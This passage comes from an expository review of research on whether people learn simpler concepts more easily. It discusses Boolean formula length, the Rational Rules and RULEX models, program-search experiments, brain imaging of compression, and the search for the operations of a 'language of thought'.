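|---|---|
| everyone is always right | 82.5% |
| formula length | 84.5% |
| algebraic complexity | 85% |
| number of settings that turn on the light | 85% |
| mental models | 86.6% |
| mental models, allowing for descriptions of when the light is off | 87.6% |

Even the best of these models did not do significantly better than assuming that everyone is always right. The small improvements are weaker evidence than they look, because Kettner and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers they then tested the model on. A high enough threshold predicts that a person gets everything right, so fitting the thresholds guaranteed every model at least the 82.5% that this assumption scores.

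There were also few errors to explain, since eight of the 28 participants made none and most of the others made only one or two. This also limits the original study, whose finding that the correct shortest formulas failed to predict difficulty rests on nine concepts and few errors. Kettner and colleagues recommend larger samples and a wider variety of tasks, including problems with more than three switches.

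### Are these measures rivals to simplicity?

Some researchers present their measures as alternatives to the simplicity principle, others as improvements on it. Aitkin and Feldman describe their results as evidence of "a simplicity principle at work in human learning". Vigo argues that invariance, rather than complexity, is the fundamental principle, but also that greater invariance makes a category simpler. In the mental-model account, a learner reduces the possibilities to as few as possible by dropping irrelevant features. All of them agree that people find a concept easier when it has more regularity.

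The results therefore count against the version of the difficulty claim in which difficulty depends on the number of literals in the shortest formula with "and", "or" and "not". They do not refute the broader claim that simpler concepts are easier to learn, and not all of them support minimum description length. The literal-counting version of algebraic complexity is a description length, but structural complexity and the sum of uncertainties in information complexity are not the length of any message. The number of mental models could be part of a code, but a receiver would also need to know what each model contains.

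The accounts also imply different things about how people learn. If people hold mental models in working memory, then a second task that occupies memory should hurt performance more on concepts that need more models. If people instead select the most informative features, then drawing attention to the two relevant features should make type II easier. Correlating complexity with accuracy cannot test either prediction.

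Defenders of the simplicity principle could accept any of these measures as the right way to quantify simplicity. But if they count every successful measure of regularity as a measure of simplicity, the failure of one measure is never evidence against the principle. The principle becomes testable when researchers choose a measure, and the operations it allows, before they see which concepts people find hard.

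## How could a learner come to favour short rules?

A measure of complexity can predict which concepts are hard to learn without explaining how learners find short descriptions. If different orders and bracketings count as different formulas, three features allow six formulas with one literal, 51,840 with four, and about 150 trillion with ten, which is the length of the shortest formula for type VI. A learner who checked a thousand formulas a second would need almost 5,000 years to check those with ten literals. Methods such as Quine–McCluskey avoid most of this work when there are few features, but the general problem is intractable. A method that quickly found the shortest formula for any large concept would also solve many other problems for which nobody has a quick method.

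People can't favour short rules by comparing every possible rule. Some psychologists work out what an ideal learner would believe if it considered short rules more probable from the start, and then ask how a person might approximate that learner. Others start with a limited search and see which rules it finds.

### A grammar that builds rules

In 2008 Goodman and colleagues proposed an ideal learner of this kind, the Rational Rules model. It builds rules with a grammar, which is a set of steps for forming expressions:

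1. Start a list of alternatives with "or" between them. At each point, either add another alternative or stop.
2. Within each alternative, start a list of conditions with "and" between them. At each point, either add another condition or stop.
3. For each condition, choose a feature.
4. Choose one of that feature's two values.

The grammar also supplies the prior. Each choice has a probability, and a rule's prior is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that build it. Every extra condition brings in more numbers below one, so longer rules have lower priors. Goodman and colleagues thought any particular values for these probabilities would be arbitrary, so they averaged over all possible values. If building a rule means going on j times and stopping k times, that series of choices has the probability

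j! × k! / (j + k + 1)!

A similar formula covers the choice of features, and it slightly favours rules that mention the same feature more than once.

In the earlier example of 16 objects with four features, the labels follow the rule "red" with one exception. The exact formula is "red or (big and triangle and striped)".

| Choices | Probability for "red" | Probability for the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
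| adding alternatives or stopping | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| adding conditions or stopping | 1/6 | 1/105 |
| features | 1/4 | 1/840 |
| values | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| all choices (the prior) | 1/288 | 1/16,934,400 |

The prior makes "red" 58,800 times as probable as the exact formula. The exact formula fits the labels better, because "red" gets one object wrong. The model allows for a small chance that any example is an outlier that the learner should ignore. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's probability by e^(−b), where a larger b means more trust in the labels.

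With b = 1, one error divides the probability of "red" by only about 2.7, so "red" remains much more probable than the exact formula. But most experiments show the same objects repeatedly, and "red" makes another error on every pass. By the eleventh pass, its probability has fallen by a factor of e¹¹, or about 59,900, and the exact formula becomes more probable. The exact formula can be written in 12 different orders in the grammar, and if all of them are counted, the switch happens on the ninth pass. Repetition had the same effect in the two-part code, but that code named the exception, whereas a Rational Rules learner who believes "red" treats the exception as a bad label and continues to misclassify that object.

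In the last step, the ideal learner makes a prediction about an object by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that include it, rather than relying on the most probable rule alone.

### How well Rational Rules fits people's answers

People seem to move from simple rules to exact ones. In one well-known set of categories, either of two features alone gives the right answer for six of the eight training objects, while an exact rule needs the other two features together. People relied on the single features at first and on the exact rule later. Goodman and colleagues' model explained 95% of the variance in the later answers with b = 7, but only 69% in the answers after one pass, with b = 1.

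Medin and Schaffer introduced another common test in 1978. It has nine training objects with four features each. The best one-feature rules classify seven of the nine correctly, and a four-literal formula classifies all nine. After training, people also classify seven new objects. Goodman and colleagues' model explained 98% of the variance in people's average answers with one adjustable number, b. RULEX, a model of simple rules plus exceptions, did equally well, and an exemplar model explained 96%, but each had at least four adjustable numbers.

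In this test, people put one new object in category A 82% of the time, far more often than any other new object. That object has the typical category A value on every feature. Rational Rules predicts this result from sharp rules, because the most probable rules all put the object in category A, although results like this had seemed to show that people compare objects with a typical case.

For the six Shepard types, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% when b = 3, which is the classic order. The rates for types III, IV and V are close to 25%, the error rate of someone who uses a rule such as "red" and gets two of the eight objects wrong. This suggests that the three types are about equally hard because the ideal learner mostly uses a simple rule that fits most of the objects, so the different lengths of the types' exact formulas matter little. When b = 1, the model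 predicts that type II is harder than these three, as in the experiment with colours. Goodman and colleagues did not know whether this match with the colour experiment was illuminating or accidental.

To predict individual answers, they assumed that each person ends up with one rule, or a few, drawn at random according to the ideal learner's probabilities. The average answer over many people is then the same as if everyone weighed every rule. On this assumption, the model explained 85% of the variance in how often people gave each of 36 combinations of answers to the seven new objects, compared with 86% for RULEX.

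Goodman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the examples left most of the concept undetermined. They showed 47 students drawings of amoebas that varied in seven two-valued features, giving 128 possible amoebas. For each concept, the students studied three to six random positive examples and two negative ones for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 amoebas without feedback. Across 140 such runs, the model assigned the students' answers an average probability of about 66% (geometric mean), compared with 50% for random guessing. Adjusting b and the rate of random errors for each run raised this to about 71%.

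Most of the students' answers fitted rules with only one or two features. In one run, 97% of a student's answers followed a one-feature rule that got one of the five examples wrong, even though another one-feature rule fitted all five. The overall finding that students favoured short rules is not fully independent of the model, because Goodman and colleagues used the model's own probabilities, which already favour short rules, to help identify each student's rule.

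*Logical word learning* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2021) applies the same approach outside the laboratory. It uses a preference for simple rules to model how children learn words for relatives, including how they first apply these words too narrowly or too broadly.

Rational Rules describes the outcome of learning but doesn't specify the steps that produce it. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation becomes intractable as problems grow, and they estimated their predictions from 30,000 random samples per run. A person in an experiment needs a method that takes less computation.

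### Simple rules first, exceptions later

RULEX is one such method. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) described it in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, and Navarro (2005) set out the order of its search in *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning*.

The learner first looks for a perfect one-feature rule, dropping each candidate at its first error. If none works, the learner tries either one-feature rules that work fairly well or two-feature rules, choosing at random which kind to try first. The learner tests each of these candidates for a minimum number of trials, then drops it if its accuracy falls below a lax standard. The learner permanently adopts a candidate that lasts to the end of the test period and meets a stricter standard. The learner starts to memorise exceptions only after adopting a rule, and each exception is harder to store when several are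 already in memory. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, set the lax standard at about 60% correct and the test period at two passes through the objects.

In the type V example, the rule "red" can pass the test, which leaves two exceptions to memorise. In type II, every one-feature rule is right only half the time, but a two-feature rule covers all eight objects. In type VI, no rule with one or two features does better than chance, so the learner has to memorise the objects themselves. The learner ends up with simple rules because the search starts with them and stops when one is good enough, even though RULEX includes no measure of length.

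Palmeri and Nosofsky tested RULEX on the individual answers of 227 students, who learned the nine-object categories from drawings of rocket ships. There are 128 ways to sort the seven new objects into two categories, but the better half of the learners produced only 31 of them. Three patterns stood out. Two matched one-feature rules, and RULEX predicted both but overestimated how common they were. It greatly underestimated the third, which seemed to come from people who compared new objects with remembered examples. ALCOVE, the model that stores examples, predicted the third pattern but underestimated the other two. RULEX explained 68% of the variance in how often the patterns occurred, and ALCOVE explained 51%.

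The two models fit the average answers almost equally well, each explaining about 99% of the variance. A good fit to averages is therefore poor evidence that everyone learns in the same way. When asked afterwards, some students said they had used simple rules and others said they had just memorised the rocket ships. Rational Rules also underestimates how often the third pattern occurs, so a mixture of strategies seems more likely than rules alone.

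RULEX does not always fit the data best, even when the task is to find a rule. In *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, Choi told participants which features mattered and asked them to work out how the features were connected. "And" was the easiest connection to learn and "exactly when" was the hardest. ALCOVE fitted these results better than RULEX did.

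### The time it takes to use a rule

If people store a compressed rule, they may need time to unpack it whenever they classify an object. Bradmetz and Mathy (2008), in *Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use*, tested this idea in experiments with 65, 49 and 84 students, using concepts with two or three features. In their model, working memory consists of several agents that exchange information about an object until its category is certain. A concept is complex if the agents must communicate a lot.

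The model predicts that people will classify some objects in a concept faster than others. Under the type IV rule "at least two of big, red and triangular", someone who checks size and then colour can accept a big red object after those two checks, but must also check the shape of a big yellow one. Bradmetz and Mathy found that the model fitted response times best when it processed information one piece at a time in a fixed order, and that this version did better than a model based on remembered examples.

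These response times are evidence that people check features in sequence, but they don't show that the sequence comes from a stored formula. Goodman and colleagues expect the slow part of a decision to be taking in the object's features rather than evaluating the rule, so in their view response times need not reflect how complex the rule is. An extra check could add time simply because the person has to look at another feature.

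### Searching for programs

Many everyday rules are procedures with several steps, and lists of features can't express these procedures. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Rule and five colleagues, reports an experiment with rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats every number, so that [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. A harder one outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

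Each participant worked on ten rules, with 11 trials per rule. On every trial, they saw an input list, typed the output they expected and then saw the right answer. An output counted as correct only if every number was right. Rule and colleagues analysed the answers of 389 people on 100 rules. Accuracy averaged 52% and ranged from 4% to 87% depending on the rule. For 54 of the rules, at least half of the learners stopped making mistakes within eight trials. Within three examples, nearly everyone learned to repeat the numbers, while about half never worked out the harder rule above.

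Rule and colleagues excluded 106 of the original 498 participants, mostly for seeming to have made little effort. In a repeat of the experiment on another website, the same criteria excluded only one person, and the results were similar.

The researchers then compared people with several computer models that build programs from the same basic operations, such as taking the first number in a list. One model, Enumerate, tries programs roughly in order of length and uses the first that fits all the examples. Even with more than a million programs per trial, it did no better than people at the 25th percentile, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length. Another model, Fleet, makes random changes to its current program and tends to keep the ones that improve it. It matched people when given 500,000 steps per trial, but did much worse with 5,000.

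Rule and colleagues' own model, MPL, searches over *metaprograms*, which are programs that revise other programs. To find the rule that repeats every number, MPL first memorises the example. It then splits the example into similar steps, in which 1 becomes 1, 1, then 3 becomes 3, 3, and so on. Finally, it compares the steps and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. The result is a short program that writes the first number twice and does the same for the rest of the list.

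With 5,000 steps per trial, MPL's rate of acquiring rules was at least 84% of its rate with 500,000. With 20 steps, its performance was still within the human range. This matters because people's median response took only 14.7 seconds. If a step takes a person half a second to a second, someone who thinks for 30 seconds has time for only 30 to 60 steps.

The results are good evidence that people don't work through all programs from shortest to longest. They are weaker evidence for the particular revisions in MPL, because Rule and colleagues chose many of the rules to suit those revisions. MPL never learned to add up a list, reverse it or find its largest number, although people's accuracy on each was well above 50%.

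### Compression in the brain

Brain imaging is another way to look for compression. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning*, Mack, Preston and Love (2020) scanned 23 people as they learned concepts of types I, II and VI. All three tasks used the same eight insects, which differed in their legs, antennae and mouthparts, but one feature mattered for type I, two for type II and three for type VI.

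For each block of 32 trials, the researchers calculated how many patterns (principal components) they needed to reproduce 90% of the variation in activity in a small region of the brain. If eight patterns were enough, the compression score would be 1 − 8/32 = 0.75. They repeated this across the whole brain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead near the midline, was the only area where the effect of the number of relevant features on the compression score changed as people learned. Activity there became more compressed when fewer features mattered.

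Mack and colleagues also used SUSTAIN, a model that groups similar objects into clusters, to estimate how selectively each person attended to the features. People whose brain activity was more compressed attended more selectively, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, type of concept and stage of learning.

Everyone learned type VI first, so practice could have affected that comparison. But the main result also held for types I and II alone, and half of the participants learned type I before type II while the other half learned them in the opposite order. Mack and colleagues caution that the region might reflect learning that happens elsewhere in the brain. *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning* reports that the attention weights in another model match the pattern of compression, although SUSTAIN inspired part of that model.

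The experiment shows that the brain can discard irrelevant features, a simple kind of compression, but not that it stores short formulas. These three types rank in the same order whether they are sorted by number of relevant features or by length of the shortest formula. Comparing types III and VI would be more informative, because both depend on all three features, but the shortest formula for type III has four literals and the one for type VI has ten.

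### Could the order of search be enough?

Someone who tries simple rules first and stops at the first one that works will end up with a simple rule, even with no stored preference for simplicity. Bradmetz and Mathy trace a similar idea in artificial intelligence to a 1967 analysis by E. Mark Gold, which they credit with showing that a learner reaches accurate hypotheses faster by testing the smallest ones first.

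Even the prior in Rational Rules could come from how a learner comes up with rules. Suppose a learner builds rules at random with the grammar and keeps the first one that fits all the labels. With three features, the grammar produces "red" about once in 216 attempts. It produces "(big and triangle) or (not big and not triangle)", in any order, about once in 510,000. If both rules fit the labels, as they did for the four labelled objects at the beginning, the learner will choose "red" about 2,400 times as often. Bayes' theorem also favours "red" by about 2,400 to 1 when the labels are certain. We therefore can't tell from the learner's choices whether the prior is a belief about which rules are likely or a by-product of which rules come to mind.

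The experiment with lists makes search order less convincing as the whole explanation. Trying programs from shortest to longest eventually finds the simplest one that fits, but people learned many rules too long for Enumerate to reach. Starting from the examples is faster, but the learner can no longer stop at the first success, because the first program to fit every example may just be a memorised copy of them, which is useless for a new list.

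MPL gets past this point because it gives short programs a higher probability. The model did far worse when Rule and colleagues removed that part of the prior, and also when they removed a separate preference for short metaprograms. So in MPL, at least, the order of search does not replace a preference for simplicity. People may have a different reason to look beyond memorised examples, since long lists are hard to remember.

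A more direct test removes the search. If people favour short rules only because they think of them first, the preference should disappear when an experimenter presents a short and a long rule side by side. Piasini and colleagues gave participants two shapes to choose between, and the preference remained. So for shapes, search order is probably not the only cause, although Bayesian averaging could explain the preference without a prior that favours short descriptions.

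## In what language should the length of a rule be measured?

The literal counts given so far for the six Shepard types all use formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". A type II rule takes four literals only because that language has no exclusive-or connective. Adding one changes which concepts count as simple.

### Exclusive or as a basic connective

With exclusive or, written "xor", the type II example, "big triangles and small circles", becomes "big xor circle", which has two literals. The type V example is the red objects, with the small yellow circle in place of the small red circle. This becomes "red xor (small and circle)", because being a small circle reverses the answer that colour alone would give. A chain of xors is true when an odd number of its parts are true, so type VI becomes "big xor red xor triangle". Types V and VI now have three literals each. Types III and IV do not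 get shorter.

| Type | With "and", "or", "not" | With xor added | With xor at an extra charge of 1.5 literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| III | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| VI | 10 | 3 | 6 |

The second column of lengths predicts that type VI is easier than types III and IV, although type VI was the hardest in nearly every experiment. These lengths correctly predict nine of the 12 differences in the classic order, while the lengths without xor predict 11. A straight line through the new lengths explains about 19% of the variance in the average error rates from 1994, down from about 95%. The new language does fix one earlier error by making type II shorter than type III.

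The remaining differences also come out right if xor is available but each use adds extra length to the rule. If the extra length is anywhere between one and two literals, type I has the shortest rule, type II the next shortest and type VI the longest, with the other three in between, which matches all 12 differences. The straight-line fit, at about 78%, is still worse than without xor. Adding length is reasonable in principle, because a grammar like the one in Rational Rules can give an operation a low probability, and a lower probability means a longer code. But for the six types, the only basis for choosing how much to add is the results it is supposed to predict.

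### Nelson Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Noah Goodman of Rational Rules) raised the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. But an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to count as grue.

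"Green" looks simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Each pair of words looks contrived when it is defined in terms of the other.

The same reversal is possible with the eight objects. We can call an object "matched" if it is a big triangle or a small circle. If the three basic features are "big", "red" and "matched", then "matched" is a one-literal rule, while "triangle" becomes "(big and matched) or (not big and not matched)", which has four literals. In the opening example, four labels left the learner to choose between "red" and "big triangles and small circles". Those two rules now tie at one literal each. If we also replace the basic feature "red" with a new word for objects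 that are either both big and red or neither, the rule "red" grows to four literals, and a learner following the simplicity principle would choose "matched".

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman described the choice of connectives as a version of the same puzzle. An exclusive or is not objectively more complex than an ordinary "or", because their relative complexity depends on which of them is basic. They also saw that if people find "red or square" easier than "red xor square", that is evidence about which operations are basic for people.

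The invariance theorem is little help with concepts this small. Adding exclusive or to the language shortens type VI by seven literals, a large change when the lengths of all six types lie between one and ten. The theorem also covers only general-purpose programming languages, and plain formulas are not such a language. A programmer can define exclusive or once and reuse it, but a formula limited to "and", "or" and "not" must write it out in full at every use. An exclusive or over n features takes n literals with the connective and at least n² without it, so the difference grows without limit as n increases.

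*Cognitive Thermometers* compares how many symbols different languages need to express the 65,536 categories that four features allow. A language with nine connectives can express each one in at most eight symbols. A language with only "not-and", which is true unless both its parts are true, needs up to 16, and one with only "or" and "not" needs up to 35. The paper adds that even with Kolmogorov complexity, a psychologist must first decide how the mind encodes the objects that a program will print. Encoding the same meanings as different strings of digits can change how they rank in complexity.

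### Working back from people's answers

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the name *language of thought* in the 1970s for the hypothesis that people think in an inner code with its own basic operations. Piantadosi and colleagues tried to find which operations this code contains. They compared many languages to see which best predicts the answers people give while learning, rather than choosing one language and checking whether its short rules are easy.

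They recruited 1,596 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a total of 108 concepts. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. On each turn they saw a set of one to five objects and judged which ones were wudsy. The objects varied in shape, colour and size, with three possible values for each. Participants then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. If they made any mistake in a set, they had to wait five seconds. The task ended after 25 sets, or about 75 objects. Each concept had two fixed sequences of sets, and about 20 people completed each sequence.

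Some concepts were Boolean, such as "circle or blue". For others, the answer depended on the rest of the set, as in "the unique largest object" or "there is another object of the same shape". Participants were right 78% of the time overall, compared with the 56% expected from guessing "yes" and "no" in the correct proportions. Some of the set-dependent concepts were easy, including "one of the smallest", but few if any participants seem to have learned the hardest ones.

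The results include the comparison between the two kinds of "or". "Circle or blue" was among the easiest third of the concepts and "circle xor blue" was in the middle third. Chance cannot explain the difference, since a random object satisfies the first rule five times in nine and the second four times in nine, which gives the same score for guessing. But one pair of concepts is a weak basis for choosing a language. The examples in one sequence might happen to be more informative, or people might do well by learning a similar but wrong rule. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore scored whole languages on all the answers, in four steps:

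1. They wrote each language as a grammar with an adjustable probability for every operation and feature. As in Rational Rules, the grammar gives shorter rules a higher prior.
2. A model learner used this prior and updated it after each labelled set. The model allowed for noise and gave recent sets more weight. If rules with a total probability of 70% included an object, the model predicted that about 70% of people would call it wudsy.
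3. They adjusted the probabilities to fit people's answers on one of the two sequences for each concept.
4. They kept those values and predicted people's answers on the other sequence.

This method uses wrong answers as well as right ones. For the concept "there is a smaller blue object", the model learner first picks out objects of the largest size, then objects that have any smaller object beside them, and only later learns the exact rule. Languages differ in which wrong rules come early, so they predict different mistakes.

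### Which connectives fit best?

The score in the table is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to all the answers on the new sequences. Scores closer to zero are better, and a model that scores one point higher than another gave the answers about 2.7 times the probability. These results are for the Boolean concepts only.

| Language | Score | Variance explained in individual answers | Variance explained in average accuracy per concept |
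|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| "and", "or", "not", "if and only if" | −16,305 | 88% | 64% |
| "and", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
| "not-and" alone | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
| the first language, with no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |

The language with the most connectives ranked first. "If and only if" is the negation of exclusive "or", so the top two languages can both express exclusive "or" briefly. Piantadosi and colleagues concluded that people have more connectives than "and", "or" and "not". Yet people found exclusive "or" harder than "or". Both findings can hold if people have exclusive "or" as an operation but it adds more to a rule's length than the others do. The same compromise worked for the six types.

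The evidence for the richer language is weaker than the ranking suggests. In a significance test with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the top-ranked language did not differ significantly from the one with only "and", "or" and "not". Even for exclusive-or concepts, the languages with and without "if and only if" predicted similar learning curves. The plainer language was also better at predicting which concepts were hard on average, which is closer to the claim about difficulty. The evidence against the language with only "not-and" is much stronger, because it scored significantly lower than the best language, by 519 points.

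People's own descriptions of the rules they learned could not settle which language to measure length in. Participants who learned "the unique tallest" and participants who learned "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest". Piantadosi and colleagues took this ambiguity as some evidence that people do not encode these concepts in English, since English would leave the rule underspecified.

### Quantifiers over objects and over properties

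A Boolean formula over an object's own features cannot express the rule "there is another object of the same shape". That rule needs a *quantifier*, such as "there is" or "for all". *First-order* quantifiers range over objects, while *second-order* quantifiers range over properties, as in "there is a colour that every object in the set has".

Piantadosi and colleagues compared 16 languages on all 108 concepts by adding or leaving out four groups of operations. The best-scoring language added the ordinary first-order quantifiers and a special one for "at most one object". It scored −79,023, while the best purely Boolean language scored −81,790, and it explained 66% of the variance in individual answers instead of 59%. It was also significantly better than the runner-up, which had extra operations for "exactly one", "exactly two" and "exactly three". Second-order quantifiers lowered the score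 by 212 to 901 points in all eight pairs of languages that differed only in whether they had them.

This evidence concerns what people readily guess from examples in this task, not what they can think, as Piantadosi and colleagues stress. They used a simplified version of second-order quantification that covered only colours, shapes and sizes. They also chose the 108 concepts by hand and acknowledged that operations for small numbers might have done better if more concepts had needed them. The same could be true of second-order quantifiers, because an operation that few concepts need mostly takes probability away from useful ones. Many participants never learned the difficult quantified concepts, so most of those concepts did little to distinguish between the languages.

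Charles Kemp's *Exploring the conceptual universe* (2012), a broader survey, supports the result about properties. It set out the possible domains of concepts systematically instead of picking interesting cases. According to Piantadosi and colleagues, Kemp's model, which looks for the rule with the shortest description, closely fitted people's behaviour across 11 domains with different logical structures. Kemp also found that people tend to quantify over objects but not over features. Two projects with different concepts and different models of learning thus reached the same conclusion on this point, though not on an exact list of operations.

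The winning language is only the best of those on the list. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) reanalysed the same answers in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*. They trained a neural network to imitate a learner with the winning operations, then tuned it on people's answers to one set of sequences. On the other set, it scored −69,424, almost 9,600 points better than the original winner. The tuning moved the network towards simpler rules, which used 2.2 fewer functions on average. For example, when the right answer was "the largest blue object", both people and the tuned network leaned towards just "blue".

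Before the tuning, the network scored −77,250, even though Lake and colleagues had given nearly all the grammar's choices equal probability instead of fitting them to people's answers. They had also removed the noise that the original model assumed in the labels. Changes like these, which kept the same operations, raised the score by about 1,770 points, whereas the language that originally scored best was only 73 points ahead of the next. Small differences in score between languages are therefore an unreliable way to decide what the language of thought contains.

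### Could an experiment identify the language at all?

A simulation can test the method because the researcher knows the right answer. Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, gave artificial learners a known language and checked whether an experimenter could infer it from their answers. They reported that the "vast majority" of Boolean languages can in principle be recovered accurately, but that success depends crucially on the design of the experiment.

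Szymanik's slides, *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, describe the simulations, which used 358 candidate languages for categories over four two-valued features. In the first design, learners saw 1, 5, 10 or 15 members of a category and judged the remaining objects. The number of learners ranged from one to 250, and their preference for short rules had one of three strengths, for a total of 25,776 simulated experiments. In the second design, learners judged all 16 objects one by one and received feedback. This design ran 1,432 times, and each run stopped when the experimenter was more than 95% sure of a language or had tested 250 learners.

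More learners, a stronger preference for short rules and a smaller stock of operations all made the language easier to identify. The preference matters because if learners hardly care how long a rule is, their answers contain little information about the language in which they measure length. When the preference was strong, the second design recovered most of the languages and rarely gave a wrong one.

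*Cognitive Thermometers*, which Szymanik co-wrote in 2026, describes the same study far more pessimistically. It reports success in "well under one percent" of the simulated experiments, and only with few operations, a strong simplicity bias and a favourable design. The two summaries probably count different things, since most languages can be recoverable under good conditions even if most experiments fail. If the second design recovered more than half of the 358 languages, it succeeded at least 180 times, or in about 13% of its 1,432 runs. The low figure therefore cannot describe that design alone, and most likely describes the first design or both together. Many of those runs had a weak bias or very few learners.

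The pessimistic summary is the better guide for research on people. Experimenters cannot choose how strongly people favour short rules, as they can with simulated learners. The simulated learners also followed the simplicity principle exactly and always used a language on the experimenter's list, but people may not do either. The method works best for languages with few operations, while Piantadosi and colleagues' results suggested that people use one with many.

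### Practice changes which operations are easy

The language may also not be fixed. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, tested whether a few minutes of practice could make "exclusive or" easier to use. Each of the 16 objects had four coloured lights, which could be on or off. Participants saw all the objects with the members of a concept outlined, then picked out the members from memory. They got feedback and tried again until they made no mistakes. The researchers measured the total time this took. They analysed data from 44 people, 23 of whom practised "exclusive or".

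Writing a, b, c and d for the lights, the two groups learned these concepts in order:

| Stage | Exclusive-or group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| warm-up | a | a |
| practice | a xor b | a or b |
| practice | a xor b xor c | a or (b and c) |
| practice | c xor d | c or d |
| first test | a and (b xor c) | a and (b xor c) |
| second test | a and (b or c) | a and (b or c) |

The computer reassigned the colours to the letters for every concept, so learning to watch a particular light did not help. The first test concept has three literals if xor is available and five if it is not. The exclusive-or group needed an average of 111 seconds to learn it, and the comparison group needed 214. The second test concept has three literals in either language, but the exclusive-or group took longer to learn it, needing 143 seconds while the comparison group needed 76.

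A larger vocabulary alone cannot explain the second result, since adding a connective never makes a concept's shortest formula longer. A change in the number of bits each operation takes can explain it. In a grammar where the probabilities add up to one, making xor more probable makes "and" and "or" less probable, so rules that use them take more bits. Tano and colleagues built a model in which an operation becomes more probable when it has helped to shorten the descriptions of earlier concepts. For the exclusive-or group, this model explained 96% of the variance in average learning times, compared with 73% for a model with fixed probabilities. Each figure is based on only six concepts.

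The experiment is small, and because it has no group without practice, we cannot tell how much of each difference comes from practice with xor and how much from the comparison group's practice with "or" and "and". Participants may also have learned a strategy, such as looking for pairs of lights that disagree, rather than a new operation in an inner code. Either way, the same concept took one group about half as long as the other, and the length of a formula in a single fixed language cannot explain that difference.

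Past experience complicates the search for a language. Tano and colleagues argue that one language may fit better than another because of what people have experienced, including during the experiment itself. "Not-and" might do badly only because it is seldom useful for describing the world. Practice could have affected the wudsy results too, since participants learned an average of about four concepts each and one person learned 80.

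### Is the principle still testable?

If the language is unrestricted, the simplicity principle can't be tested, because someone can always write a code that gives the shortest words to whichever concepts turned out to be easiest. Adding extra length for xor is a mild case of this. It puts the six types in the right order, but it would support the principle only if the same added length also predicted the difficulty of other concepts.

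The last row of the earlier table gives a better test, because it keeps the language fixed and removes only the preference for short rules. Removing it worsened the score by 2,825 points and left the model almost unable to predict which concepts people would find hard. Even "not-and" with a preference for short rules beat the best language without one by about 2,300 points. So for these Boolean concepts, the preference for short rules mattered more than the choice among the connective languages. The no-preference model had far fewer adjustable numbers, which may have contributed to the gap, although all the scores came from sequences not used for fitting.

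Those sequences were new but used the same concepts. A harder test would use some concepts to set how much each operation adds to a rule's length, then predict the answers on others. Lake and colleagues tested their network this way on 11 concepts absent from the tuning data, and the tuning still improved its predictions by at least 482 points. The length that xor adds could be tested in the same way.

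Researchers can also look for evidence of the operations outside concept learning. Szymanik's slides describe attempts to infer them from number words and from the conclusions people draw in syllogisms. This evidence could fix the language in advance, but the predictions would still have to account for the concepts participants had already learned.

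## When several rules fit, do people choose the simplest?

Earlier learning can also influence which rule people choose when several fit the examples. Tests of how difficult a rule is to learn usually use examples that fit only one rule, so they usually can't show whether people prefer the simplest one. Testing that preference requires examples that fit at least two rules, followed by new objects that those rules classify differently.

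### Examples that fit two rules

In an online experiment with 100 participants, each object was a box with six symbols in random positions. Each symbol came from a different pair, such as a plus sign and a multiplication sign. Participants studied a set of labeled boxes, then had to pick out the positive examples without the labels, trying again until they made no mistakes. Finally, they chose from new boxes without feedback.

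In the first problem, the examples fitted both "a or b" and "c and d", where each letter stands for a different symbol. Of the 64 possible boxes, the 12 that satisfied both rules were the positive examples, and the 12 that satisfied neither were the negative examples. The rules disagree about the other 40. Any rule that fits the 24 examples has to mention either both a and b or both c and d, so people's choices among the new boxes show which pair they used.

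Seventy-seven people followed "c and d", 11 followed "a or b", and 12 followed neither. Nine people had described what the negative examples had in common, which turns an "and" into an "or", but even if all nine are moved to the "or" group, the count is still 68 to 20. People therefore prefer "and" to "or" as well as learning it faster, and formula length explains neither the preference nor the difference in speed.

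Three later problems tested rule length directly. In each, the examples fitted both a two-literal rule and an eight-literal rule. Of the 300 answers, 280 followed the short rule, two followed the long one and 18 followed neither. This result is clear, but the difference in length was extreme, so we can't infer from it whether people would choose a three-literal rule over a four-literal one. Most participants also probably never thought of the eight-literal rule, so they did not reject it.

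In the last problem, both rules had the same form and two literals each, but one used symbols that had been useful in the previous problem. People favored these familiar symbols, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 (only the new symbols) to 1 (only the familiar ones), where random choices would average 0.5.

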